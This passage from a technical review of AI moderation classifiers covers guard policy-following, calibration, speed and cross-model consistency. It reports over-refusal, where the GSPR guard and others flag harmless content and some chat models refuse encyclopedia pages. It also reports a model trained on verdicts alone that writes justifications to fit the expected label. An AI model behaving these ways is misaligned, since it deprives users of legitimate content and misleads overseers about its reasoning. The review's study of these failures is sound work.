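Song and colleagues calculate this share for each image and type of risk, then average the results. A model that ignores the policy scores zero because it gives the same verdict twice, while random guessing scores about 25%.

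Llama Guard 4 had a policy-shift score of 1.6%. This is far below random guessing, so the guard must have given the same verdict to both members of nearly every pair. Another guard, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, had a respectable F1 of 59% but a policy-shift score of 3.2%. The leading chat models did better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8%, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6%, though even Gemini failed on about half of the pairs.

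The highest score, 72.1%, came from PolicyShiftGuard-7B, a guard that Song and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model that scored 4.8%. The key part of its training used pairs like those in the test, where the same image appears once with a policy that blocks it and once with a policy that allows it. The training penalized the model unless it rated the image as clearly more likely to be a violation under the blocking policy. Without this penalty, the guard's average F1 fell from 77% to 59%.

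This suggests that a guard's insensitivity to policy comes from its training and that developers can correct it. But the new guard had an advantage, because Song and colleagues wrote its training policies in the same style as the test policies. On the half of the benchmark with policies it hadn't seen, its policy-shift score was still higher than Gemini's (70% against 56%), but its overall accuracy was lower (70% against 78%). The gold labels are also imperfect. Three models voted on what each image showed, and fixed rules turned those votes into verdicts. People who judged the cases without seeing the labels agreed with the labels 88% to 90% of the time.

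### Training for a single moderation task

A platform can also train a model on its own decisions, but the usual obstacle is the time it takes to collect labels. According to Liu and colleagues at Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Collecting a few thousand good labels usually takes several months.

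Liu and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could work with fewer. The model receives a policy and a piece of content, then writes several attempts, each with its reasoning and a verdict. A program rewards the attempts whose verdict matches the expert label. Training then makes the better attempts more likely, using their rewards relative to the group:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward for the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

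If the model's attempts at an example are all right or all wrong, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from it. The most useful examples are the ones the model sometimes gets right. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues kept only the 61 examples on which an untrained model gave inconsistent answers. Training on these gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set of 677.

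On three tasks from Meta's products, reinforcement learning on 200 to 661 examples often matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands. If this holds elsewhere, a platform could train a useful classifier on the first few hundred labels from its policy staff, before any reviewers had finished their training. Retraining after a policy change would also be much cheaper.

When the reward depended only on the final verdict, the model's explanations shrank during training from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and it increasingly wrote justifications to fit the expected label. To counter this, Liu and colleagues added rewards for explanations of a suitable length and for reasoning that followed the policy. With these rewards, the F1 of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.49 to 0.61 on one task, although the confidence intervals overlapped. A platform that shows such explanations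 to users should therefore check them separately from the verdicts.

Liu and colleagues don't identify the three tasks or compare the trained models with a leading commercial model. They also didn't change a policy after training, so the results can't show whether the models learned to apply a written rule or learned the pattern of past decisions. This may not matter much for a platform with a stable policy, but a model that had only learned past decisions would keep enforcing an old rule after the platform dropped it.

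### Over-refusal in guards

A guard usually starts as a chat model with refusal training, so it could inherit a tendency to treat alarming words as a sign of harm. Guard training could also create this tendency, because much of the data consists of the same kinds of harmful requests used in refusal training.

Li, Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 19 taxonomies to train a guard classifier, GSPR, to apply whichever categories the prompt supplied. Two students examined 80 of its wrong verdicts on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set. They attributed 20 to a misreading of the policy and 17 to over-refusal, meaning that GSPR was too cautious and flagged allowed content. In another 10, the reasoning contradicted the verdict, and in 4, GSPR invented details. The analysis gives no category for the other 29.

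The 17 cases probably understate the problem. The accuracy and F1 that Li, Zeng and colleagues report imply that GSPR wrongly flagged about 230 of the 1,142 harmless prompts in this set and missed only about 30 of the 415 harmful ones, so most of the 80 errors were probably wrong flags, whatever their cause. A guard that applies a rule too broadly is misreading the policy, but this has the same effect on users as over-refusal, because their harmless posts are removed.

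By the same calculation, the chat model behind GSPR wrongly flagged only about 30 of the harmless prompts before guard training, but it caught just 62% of the harmful ones, compared with GSPR's 92%. Guard training thus seems to have caused most of the false alarms while helping the model catch more harmful prompts, even though the training data included more than a thousand harmless prompts from the over-refusal test OR-Bench. This comparison can't rule out that the original model's refusal training also contributed, since it didn't include a guard built from a model without that training.

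### Speed and cost

Speed is the clearest advantage of a guard with a fixed taxonomy. It needs to output only a word or two, while a model that reasons in writing may produce hundreds. Kazemi Rad and colleagues, at the bank Capital One, timed several guards and chat models on a server with four A100 graphics processors. They also tested how well each applied policies that the prompt supplied:

| Model | Type | Seconds per verdict | F1 with supplied policies |
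|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Fixed-taxonomy guard | 0.8 | 73.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | Fixed-taxonomy guard | 1.4 | 77.5% |
| DynaGuard 8B, without reasoning | Guard with supplied policy | 2.3 | 79.6% |
| DynaGuard 8B, with reasoning | Guard with supplied policy | 6.7 | 79.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | Guard with supplied policy | 8.1 | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | Guard with supplied policy | 63.0 | 77.7% |
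| Gemma 4 26B | Chat model | 3.9 | 88.8% |

More reasoning did not help the guards. DynaGuard took almost three times as long for the same F1, and gpt-oss-safeguard did worse at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. Gemma 4, an ordinary chat model, had the best F1 in the table and was twice as fast as gpt-oss-safeguard at low effort. The fixed-taxonomy guards scored surprisingly well for models not designed to use the supplied policies. Models must be able to do much of this test with only a general sense of harm, so the test is weaker evidence of policy-following than the deletion test or PolicyShiftBench.

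These differences are large at the scale of a platform. If each server handled one post at a time, a million posts a day would need about 10 servers with Llama Guard 3, 45 with Gemma 4, 94 with gpt-oss-safeguard at low effort and 729 at high effort. Batching posts would reduce these numbers. Commercial models don't require the platform to run its own servers, but they charge for each call. At the prices Majumdar and colleagues paid, a million posts would cost up to about $12,000 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $16,000 with GPT-5.6 Terra, depending on how much of the policy the prompt included.

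Kazemi Rad and colleagues trained their own guard, AdaGuard, to save time by reasoning only about the rules it predicted would be difficult. It took 7.5 seconds per verdict, compared with 11.6 when it reasoned about every rule, and its F1 with supplied policies was 88.2% either way. Without reasoning, it took 2.6 seconds and scored 86.6%, which is probably good enough for many platforms.

OpenAI instead uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that its slower internal guard examines. The system can't catch violations that these classifiers miss. If they forward 90% of violations and the guard flags 80% of those it receives, the system catches 72%. To keep recall high, the platform has to set the classifiers' threshold low and let the guard filter out the false positives.

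A platform could instead run both a guard and a chat model on every post and send the post for review if either flags it. The second model may add little, however, because guards and chat models tend to miss the same indirectly worded content, according to Karne's *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026).

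## Measurements of how far confidence can be trusted

Besides adding a second model, a platform can catch a classifier's mistakes by having people check the verdicts the classifier is least sure of. This works only if the classifier's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong.

Suppose a classifier gives each post a violation score between 0 and 1. The platform removes posts that score 0.95 or more, sends those between 0.40 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leaves the rest up. If the scores are calibrated, at least 95% of the removals will be correct. But if only 80% of posts that score 0.95 are violations, one in five of those removals will be a mistake that no reviewer sees. A low score can also express high confidence, since a score of 0.03 means 97% confidence that the post is allowed.

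### Expected calibration error

The usual measure sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that are right:

expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (verdicts in the bin ÷ all verdicts) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 800 verdicts at a confidence of 0.95, of which 80% are right, and 200 at 0.60, of which 55% are right. Its calibration error is:

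(800 ÷ 1,000) × |0.80 − 0.95| + (200 ÷ 1,000) × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.13, or 13%

A low calibration error doesn't make a classifier useful. On Bluesky, 2.7% of random posts were violations, so a program that answered "no violation" every time with a confidence of 0.973 would have a calibration error of zero without catching any violations.

A model with a relatively low calibration error can still miss many harmful texts. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open chat models on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. OLMo-2-7B had one of the two lowest calibration errors (12.7%) but missed 54% of the harmful texts. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest error (36.8%) because it confidently flagged 85% of the harmless texts.

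### Three sources of confidence

A platform can take a model's confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its verdict, as in the guard scores described earlier. It can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as 8 out of 10, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Four "violation" verdicts out of five, for example, give a confidence of 0.8.

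The last two work with any interface that returns text, although five samples cost roughly five times as much as one. Word probabilities are available only if the developer exposes them. Hu could get them from OpenAI's interface for gpt-4.1-mini but not for gpt-5.4-mini, a reasoning model. A platform that moves to a newer model may therefore lose the scores its thresholds are based on.

In Hu's test, the confidence that models stated was better calibrated than their word probabilities, with errors of 4% to 19% compared with 13% to 37%. But for all six models, word probabilities were better at ranking wrong verdicts below correct ones. Agreement across five samples was a weaker guide.

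Calibration and ranking are separate properties. A model that assigns 80% confidence to every post and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to choose which posts a person should check.

### Guard classifiers in 2024

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard classifiers on twelve public datasets, and later studies of guards build on it. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on users' prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on chatbots' responses, at 11.4%. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified.

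The averages also hide large differences between datasets. WildGuard's calibration error was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set. On prompts that used jailbreaks, its calibration error was 34.9% despite an F1 of 92.8%. An F1 that high means at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, which is too few for overconfidence to explain the calibration error. Either WildGuard assigned low confidence to many correct verdicts, or one of the figures is mistaken.

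Some of the scores depended on more than the text under review. Llama Guard 3 was supposed to rate a chatbot's response, but its scores also reflected the request. When Liu and colleagues replaced the response with a single blank space, the model gave the blank a 62.9% chance of being safe after a safe request, but only 16.4% after an unsafe one. A platform that includes the thread with each post should check for the same problem, since a harmless reply could get a high harm score because of the post above it.

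### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing the log-odds behind each score by a single number, T:

log(new p ÷ (1 − new p)) = log(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ T

A temperature T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. In the two-bin example, a T of 2.1 turns 0.95 into 0.80 and 0.60 into 0.55, which reduces the calibration error from 13% to almost zero. Temperature scaling never changes a verdict or the order of the scores, so the model still gets 250 of the 1,000 verdicts wrong.

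Developers choose T using labeled examples. Liu and colleagues chose it on XSTest, the over-refusal test, and applied it to all the other datasets. When the guards classified responses, this reduced the average error for eight of the nine, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. It made little difference when they classified prompts.

Hu got much better results, reducing calibration error to between a third and a sixth of its original size. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which shows how overconfident the models were. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the test items and measured the error on the other half, so the two sets were alike. This similarity probably explains much of the difference in results, although the two studies also tested different models.

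Contextual calibration needs no labeled examples. The developer gives the model an empty input, records how far it leans towards one label, and divides that lean out of later scores. The original Llama Guard gave a blank space a 75.5% chance of being safe. If it then gave a post 60% for "safe" and 40% for "unsafe", the correction would be:

safe: 0.60 ÷ 0.755 = 0.79  
unsafe: 0.40 ÷ 0.245 = 1.63

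Rescaling the scores to add up to 1 gives an "unsafe" score of 0.67, so this method can reverse a verdict. It reduced the average error on prompts for five of six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On responses, it made seven of the nine guards worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that a blank input is a poor way to estimate a model's bias toward one verdict when the real input contains a whole exchange. A platform should therefore test the method on labeled posts before using it, and needing those labels makes the method much less appealing.

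Neither method accounts for the base rate, which lowered precision from 94% to 31% in an earlier example. If that classifier's scores were calibrated on the balanced test set, its flags would have an average confidence of 0.94 on Bluesky too, but more than two thirds of them would be wrong. A platform that knows its base rate can adjust the scores for it, but real posts also differ from benchmark texts in other ways. Calibration figures from benchmarks, including those from Hu's balanced set, are therefore weak evidence of how often flags with a score of 0.9 would be correct on a live platform. The platform has to label a random sample of its own posts to find out.

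### Newer guards and chat models

Some newer guards are better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, which hides parts of a text and measures how well it can restore them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. Its verdict is whichever assumption gives the better reconstruction. Because every word contributes to the score, one alarming phrase should have less influence. LLaDA-Guard's calibration error was 8.8%, compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard.

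Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built a guard for text and images that outputs only a single probability. Its calibration error was 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), training for robustness to changes in wording reduced the calibration error of existing Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%. The 8-billion-parameter version still had an error of at least 23% on BeaverTails, a public set of chatbot exchanges.

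Hu's four guard models were better calibrated than the six chat models on benchmarks the guards had not trained on, with average calibration errors of 13% and 20.5% respectively. The guards also raised fewer false alarms, but two of them missed many harmful texts (34.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 50.2% for ShieldGemma). A platform that chose among these models on calibration alone could end up with one that misses half the violations.

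Small chat models often give extreme scores on real posts too. *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025) asked three of them, from Google, Alibaba and Mistral, whether political tweets were offensive. In 84% of cases, the probability of "offensive" was above 0.95 or no higher than 0.05. None of the models wrote out reasoning before answering, so written reasoning isn't the only cause of extreme scores.

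### What reasoning does to the scores

Reasoning before the verdict seems to make a model's confidence less reliable. Once a model has written "this post threatens a named person, so it breaks the rule", it is almost certain to answer "violation". The probability of "violation" then mostly reflects whether the verdict follows from the reasoning, and the reasoning may be wrong.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tracked how models' verdicts changed during reasoning by stopping them partway and reading off the verdict they would have given. In one case, the probability a model gave that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. Averaged over all the false alarms, this probability rose steadily as the model wrote.

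They also compared the same models with and without reasoning. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but the models caught fewer unsafe texts with it when the threshold was high enough to flag no more than 1% of safe texts. At that threshold, a version of Llama 3 8B trained as a safety classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. At Bluesky's base rate, 53% of its flags would be correct without reasoning and 28% with it.

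QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, shows how the source of the score matters. The table gives its average recall when it wrongly flagged at most 1% of safe texts:

| Source of the score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, stated confidence gave zero recall on five of the nine datasets. Models tend to choose from a few round numbers. If 3% of the safe texts get "95", the platform must either flag all of them or raise the threshold above 95 and miss the unsafe texts with that score.

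Na found the same pattern in GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which reasons before giving its verdict. Nearly all of its scores (99.8%) were at zero or one. Repeated sampling helped little, because two separate chains of reasoning about the same text led to the same verdict 97.5% of the time. The model's F1 on text was only about 79%, so it must have repeated many of its mistakes, and high agreement did not show that its verdicts were right.

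Reasoning doesn't always damage calibration, however. Hu also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to reason by training on another model's output. Its calibration error was 10.9%, compared with 36.8% for the ordinary version. But the ordinary version had a lot of room for improvement because it flagged almost everything, and the extra training may have helped as much as the reasoning did.

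Liu and colleagues at Meta, who met the same problem on real moderation tasks, tried two remedies. One was to sample several chains of reasoning and average the resulting probabilities:

P(violation) = average over sampled chains of P(violation, given that chain)

Researchers measured what share of violations the model could catch while keeping 90% of its flags correct. On one task, averaging over four or five sampled reasoning chains raised this share by 5 percentage points compared with using the model's single most likely chain. One randomly sampled chain raised it by 3 points, so the averaging itself may have added little.

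The other remedy worked far better. The model made an initial decision, answered specific questions about the evidence, such as whether the post contained a link, and then made a final decision. This raised recall at 90% precision from 5% to 59% on another task. The test covered only that task, but a platform could try the method easily because it only changes the prompt.

### Stated certainty about hate speech

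Many platforms that use a commercial model will have to rely on the confidence it states. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) tested Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 on implicit hate speech and described limits in their calibration. In 2026, Selvaganapathy and Nasim found overconfidence so widespread that they called self-reported certainty unreliable. The models they tested were right on only 64% to 69% of posts, so calibrated confidence would have averaged about the same.

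In *Leveraging Large Language Models in Detecting Anti-LGBTQIA+ User-generated Texts*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also reported overconfidence, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to label 4,299 comments from YouTube, Reddit and X and to state a percentage for each. They computed a Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0). DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.61 with an accuracy of 86.6%, but at that accuracy its score could not have exceeded about 0.35 if its stated confidence never fell below 50%.

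A likely explanation is that the calculation treated every stated percentage as the probability of abuse, even when the model had labeled the comment normal. A comment labeled normal with 90% confidence would then count as 90% likely to be abusive. If the calibration curves contain the same mistake, they would make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

### Preference training

Chat models could be overconfident because preference training rewards responses that people or other models rate highly, without requiring the model's word probabilities to match how often it is right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy before this training, but matched it much less closely afterwards.

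It is less clear how far this applies to moderation. All six of Hu's chat models were overconfident, consistent with the GPT-4 result, but Hu didn't test their versions from before preference training. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found overconfidence in models with very little safety training and in heavily trained ones, so refusal training alone probably isn't responsible. Other kinds of training also affect the scores. When Chegini and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on safety labels, its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate rose by 8.2 percentage points without reasoning and fell by 15.7 points with it. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would have to test one model before and after that stage on the same posts and policy.

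### Sending uncertain posts to people

An invented example shows what overconfidence costs when people review the doubtful cases. A model gives verdicts on 10,000 posts, and the platform sends every verdict with a confidence below 0.90 to a reviewer, who always corrects mistakes. With calibrated scores, the verdicts might fall into three groups:

- 7,000 verdicts at 0.98, of which 140 are wrong
- 2,000 verdicts at 0.80, of which 400 are wrong
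- 1,000 verdicts at 0.60, of which 400 are wrong

The reviewers read 3,000 posts and correct 800 of the 940 errors, so 140 escape.

If the model gives the same verdicts but is overconfident, so that 0.80 becomes 0.95 and 0.60 becomes 0.70, the middle group no longer reaches the reviewers. They read 1,000 posts and correct 400 errors, leaving 540 uncorrected. The platform can fix this with temperature scaling or a higher threshold, because the doubtful verdicts still have lower confidence than the others.

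It can't fix scores that have lost their order. Suppose that reasoning pushes 9,700 verdicts to 0.999, including 840 of the errors, and leaves only 300 verdicts below 0.90:

| Scores | Posts reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 3,000 | 800 | 140 |
| Overconfident, in the same order | 1,000 | 400 | 540 |
| Overconfident, with the order lost | 300 | 100 | 840 |

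If reviewers had time to review 3,000 posts in the last case, they would have to pick the other 2,700 at random. They would find about 234 more errors and still miss 606.

Measurements on real models show both good and poor ranking. Hu and Na each calculated how many errors would remain if people reviewed the half of the texts on which a model was least confident. Scaled to 10,000 texts, with a random half for comparison, the results are:

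| Model | Errors before review | Errors that escape, random half reviewed | Errors that escape, least confident half reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Na's guard | 1,720 | 860 | 275 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,360 | 680 | 220 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,730 | 865 | 420 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3,210 | 1,605 | 1,235 |

Confidence was useful for every model, but much less useful for OLMo-2-7B, despite its low calibration error. The gold labels classify every text as clearly harmful or harmless, so some of the remaining "errors" may be posts that people would also disagree about.

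No large platform could have people read half of its posts. If a platform gets a million posts a day and has enough reviewers for 2% of them, the important measure is how many of the model's errors fall among its 20,000 least confident verdicts. Reviewers also have to check a random sample of the posts that the model removed or left up without review, to find mistakes among its confident verdicts.

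## Measurements of consistency across models, languages and time

A platform can rely on its measured error rates only while its classifier keeps giving the same verdicts. Researchers have tested this by changing one thing at a time, and each kind of failure has a different consequence for a user who loses a post:

| What stays the same | What changes | What a different verdict means for the user |
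|---|---|---|
| The post and the model | Nothing, but the model runs again | The removal was partly luck, and an appeal to the same model could succeed for no reason |
| The meaning and the model | The wording or spelling | Someone else can say the same thing and keep their post |
| The post | The model | The platform's choice of supplier, which users rarely know about, decided the outcome |
| The post and the service | The date | A post that was acceptable in June can break the same rule in September |

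A classifier can be consistent in all four ways and still be useless, as a program that never flags anything would be. Inconsistency is more informative, because when two verdicts differ on the same post under the same rule, one of them must be wrong.

### Seven systems on the same sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave identical sentences to seven systems available in 2024. Four were the chat models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The other three were Perspective and two moderation endpoints, from OpenAI and Mistral, that return a score and a flag for any text.

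A program assembled each hostile sentence from a quantifier ("all" or "some"), one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase and, in most cases, an ending that called for action. One possible result is "All college students are ruining our country, and we need to act now before it's too late." The groups included religions, races, occupations and political camps, and some of the names were slurs. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hostile sentences, for a total of 958,500. About 379,000 more sentences were positive or neutral.

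The chat models received a short prompt that asked for a hate speech rating from 1 to 10 and a decision on whether to flag the sentence. It gave no definition of hate speech. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint. The gap depended on the target:

| Target of the sentences | Highest average score | Lowest average score |
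|---|---|---|
| "Woke people" | 0.94 (Mistral's endpoint) | 0.42 (OpenAI's endpoint) |
| Christians | 0.97 (Mistral's endpoint) | 0.59 (Perspective and GPT-4o) |
| Asians | 1.00 (Mistral's endpoint) | 0.63 (Perspective) |
| Black people, named by the most severe slur | 1.00 (Mistral's endpoint and Claude) | 0.81 (Perspective) |

Scores varied least for sentences about sexual orientation, gender and race, and most for those about education, class and special interests. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2.

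These differences in score don't translate directly into different verdicts. An endpoint's 0.6 is its confidence that a text breaks its rules, while a chat model's 6 out of 10 is a rating of how hateful the text is. The endpoints also used different cut-offs. OpenAI's flagged texts that scored above about 0.40 and Mistral's flagged those above about 0.63, so a text that scored 0.5 on both would be flagged only by OpenAI's.

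Fasching and Lelkes also treat widely spread scores as a sign of inconsistency. This is doubtful because the sentences ranged from complaints that a group is too sensitive to calls for its extermination, which a good classifier should score differently. Mistral's endpoint had the most uniform scores because it rated nearly everything close to the maximum.

The endpoints conflict most clearly on the positive sentences. Mistral's endpoint gave praise of Ku Klux Klan members an average score above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.03. Neither endpoint was given a rule, so each applied its own. Mistral's score would suit a platform that bans praise of hate groups, and OpenAI's would suit one that bans only attacks on people.

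Random variation did not explain the disagreement between systems. In a side test, the four chat models rated 1,000 sentences with ten different prompts, ten times per prompt. Each model agreed with itself across prompts, scoring above 0.9 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two sets of labels, but the models still disagreed substantially with one another.

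Some of the ten prompts contained specific definitions of hate speech, so the stable verdicts may mean that the models ignored those definitions. Alternatively, the sentences may have been so blatant that any definition covered them. Persona instructions can change verdicts. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B flagged more hate speech with a left-wing persona than with a right-wing one, whichever political group the text attacked. Two larger models became more sensitive to attacks on their persona's own side.

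Synthetic sentences let researchers isolate the effect of the target group, but they leave out most of what makes moderation difficult, including the surrounding thread, coded language and a speaker whose identity could matter. The hostile sentences also have no gold labels under a platform's policy, so the study shows that the systems differ but not which is right. It also cannot show how often they would differ on a live platform, where most posts are harmless and most classifiers would probably leave them alone.

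### A similar test on newer models

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran a related experiment in September 2026 on four models from Chinese developers. They filled 421 templates from HateCheck, a test set for hate speech classifiers, with each of seven groups in turn. On the full set, every model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful sentences) above 95% against HateCheck's gold labels.

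Changing only the group named in a hateful template changed some verdicts in 10.5% of templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. It classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but treated the version about women as dislike of one individual. The words "like you" make the target equally ambiguous in both sentences.

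When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gap for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change that chance could explain. The effect was clearer for sentences about immigrants. Hy4 missed more of these after receiving the definition, which doesn't mention immigration status. Those misses are errors according to HateCheck's labels, but they are consistent with a defensible reading of the definition.

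HateCheck also pairs sentences with versions that have altered spelling. When Hy4 misjudged one sentence in a pair, it tended to misjudge the other too (a correlation of 0.55), so its errors were fairly consistent across spellings. In Mittal's audit, by contrast, rewording a harmful request often stopped the model from refusing. Verdicts may change less than refusals do when text is reworded, although respelling a sentence is a milder change than putting it into slang or another language.

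Agreement between models doesn't guarantee accuracy either. All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, whereas independent errors would have produced about three such cases. Of the 26 sentences, 24 abused an individual or another target outside HateCheck's protected groups, as in "You are human garbage." The models classified these as hate speech, but HateCheck's definition excludes them. Those flags would be useful to a platform that bans personal abuse but wrong under a rule limited to hate speech.

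Wang and Song used different models and different sentences than the 2024 comparison did, and they included no American models, so their results can't show whether the leading systems have converged since then.

### Models used as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models to label safety data. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked five models from the GPT-4o and Qwen families whether chatbot responses from the drugs and weapons part of the BeaverTails dataset were safe. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items, even when both came from the same family.

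The disagreements seem partly systematic. For each model, Oesterling and colleagues weighted 483 concepts, such as ammunition, by how strongly they pushed the model towards "unsafe". These weights alone predicted 73% to 82% of each model's labels. If two models weigh the same content differently, rerunning them won't reduce their disagreement.

BeaverTails comes without detailed labeling guidelines, so a written policy might reduce such disagreement. In ModerationBench, Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 Bluesky's full policy. On posts that Bluesky had moderated, the two models' agreement with each other was 0.78 on Gwet's AC1. Like kappa, AC1 corrects for chance agreement, but it estimates chance agreement differently, so this score is not equivalent to a kappa of 0.78.

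The models could choose from eleven labels, including "no moderation needed". If the agreement score of 0.78 covers all eleven, the correction for chance is small and the models gave different labels to about a fifth of the posts. Some of these differences would matter little to a user, such as whether an adult image is "sexual" or "porn", but others determine whether a post gets a label at all. Gemma called some posts "rude" that Qwen considered acceptable. To support their choices, Gemma tended to quote the policy's definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to quote the exceptions. Agreement was higher on the other subsets of posts, which contain fewer violations.

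### Languages and locations

A global platform applies one policy in many languages. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) measured how chat models' replies vary with language and location. The team wrote 1,118 sensitive statements and questions, translated them into 13 languages and collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models. Requests to commercial models went through connections in 12 countries.

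They counted two kinds of moderated reply. "Hard" moderation was a refusal, and "soft" moderation was an answer that was evasive, incomplete, misleading or full of disclaimers:

| Language of the prompt | Hard | Soft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 8.9% | 24.9% | 33.8% |
| German | 13.3% | 14.3% | 27.6% |

Portuguese had the lowest total, 22.4%. The high rate of soft moderation in Zulu may reflect a poor understanding of the language rather than caution, because the category includes irrelevant replies and requests for clarification. It also includes replies that politely disagree with a hateful statement. Of the three classifiers that voted on soft moderation, one found it in 54% of replies and the other two in about 16%.

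The effect of location is less certain. Requests from Russia had the highest average moderation rate, 33.0%, compared with 29.8% overall. But OpenAI's and Google's models were unavailable there, and GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate of any model, so the Russian average may be high because it covers a different set of models.

Lipphardt and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated its replies to statements about German politics in over 50% of queries sent from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. However, they sent each query only once, and they chose up to half of the statements in each set at random, so the samples may have differed between countries.

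Location would also matter less in moderation, because requests come from the platform's server wherever the user lives, but posts would still be in different languages. The study didn't test the models on judging posts, so it gives no error rates for verdicts in Zulu or German. Its results are still a reason for platforms to measure those rates separately for each language.

### One summer of repeated tests

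Measuring change over time requires sending models the same material repeatedly. Dai, Lurie and colleagues did this from June to September 2025 with 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). Most topics came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and ranged from gun policy to online dating. Another 20 are heavily censored on the Chinese web.

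About every two weeks, a program sent GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and later GPT-5 a page with the instruction "repeat after me." DeepSeek received every page in both English and Chinese. A refusal to repeat the text counted as a flag. OpenAI's moderation endpoint received the pages without an instruction.

| System | Pages flagged | Flagged on sensitive Chinese topics | Pages whose outcome changed between runs |
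|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 0.1% |

DeepSeek was the most consistent system and also refused nearly a third of encyclopedia pages on sensitive Chinese topics. Its overall refusal rates were almost the same in English and Chinese. In English, it most often refused pages about freedom of speech and liberalism in China, while in Chinese it more often refused pages about the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule.

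Dai and colleagues take the drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 as confirmation that OpenAI had reduced them. But the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals was that the text was too long, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those, both models refused slightly more than 1% of pages. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4.1 refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long, yet repeated more than 380 longer pages.

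The largest change in the results from OpenAI's endpoint came with a new version. An older version flagged 12 of 3,774 entries (a page counts once for each topic it belongs to). The newer version flagged 90 at first and 89 or 90 in every later complete run. A platform that upgraded would have had more than seven times as many of these entries flagged without changing its own rules.

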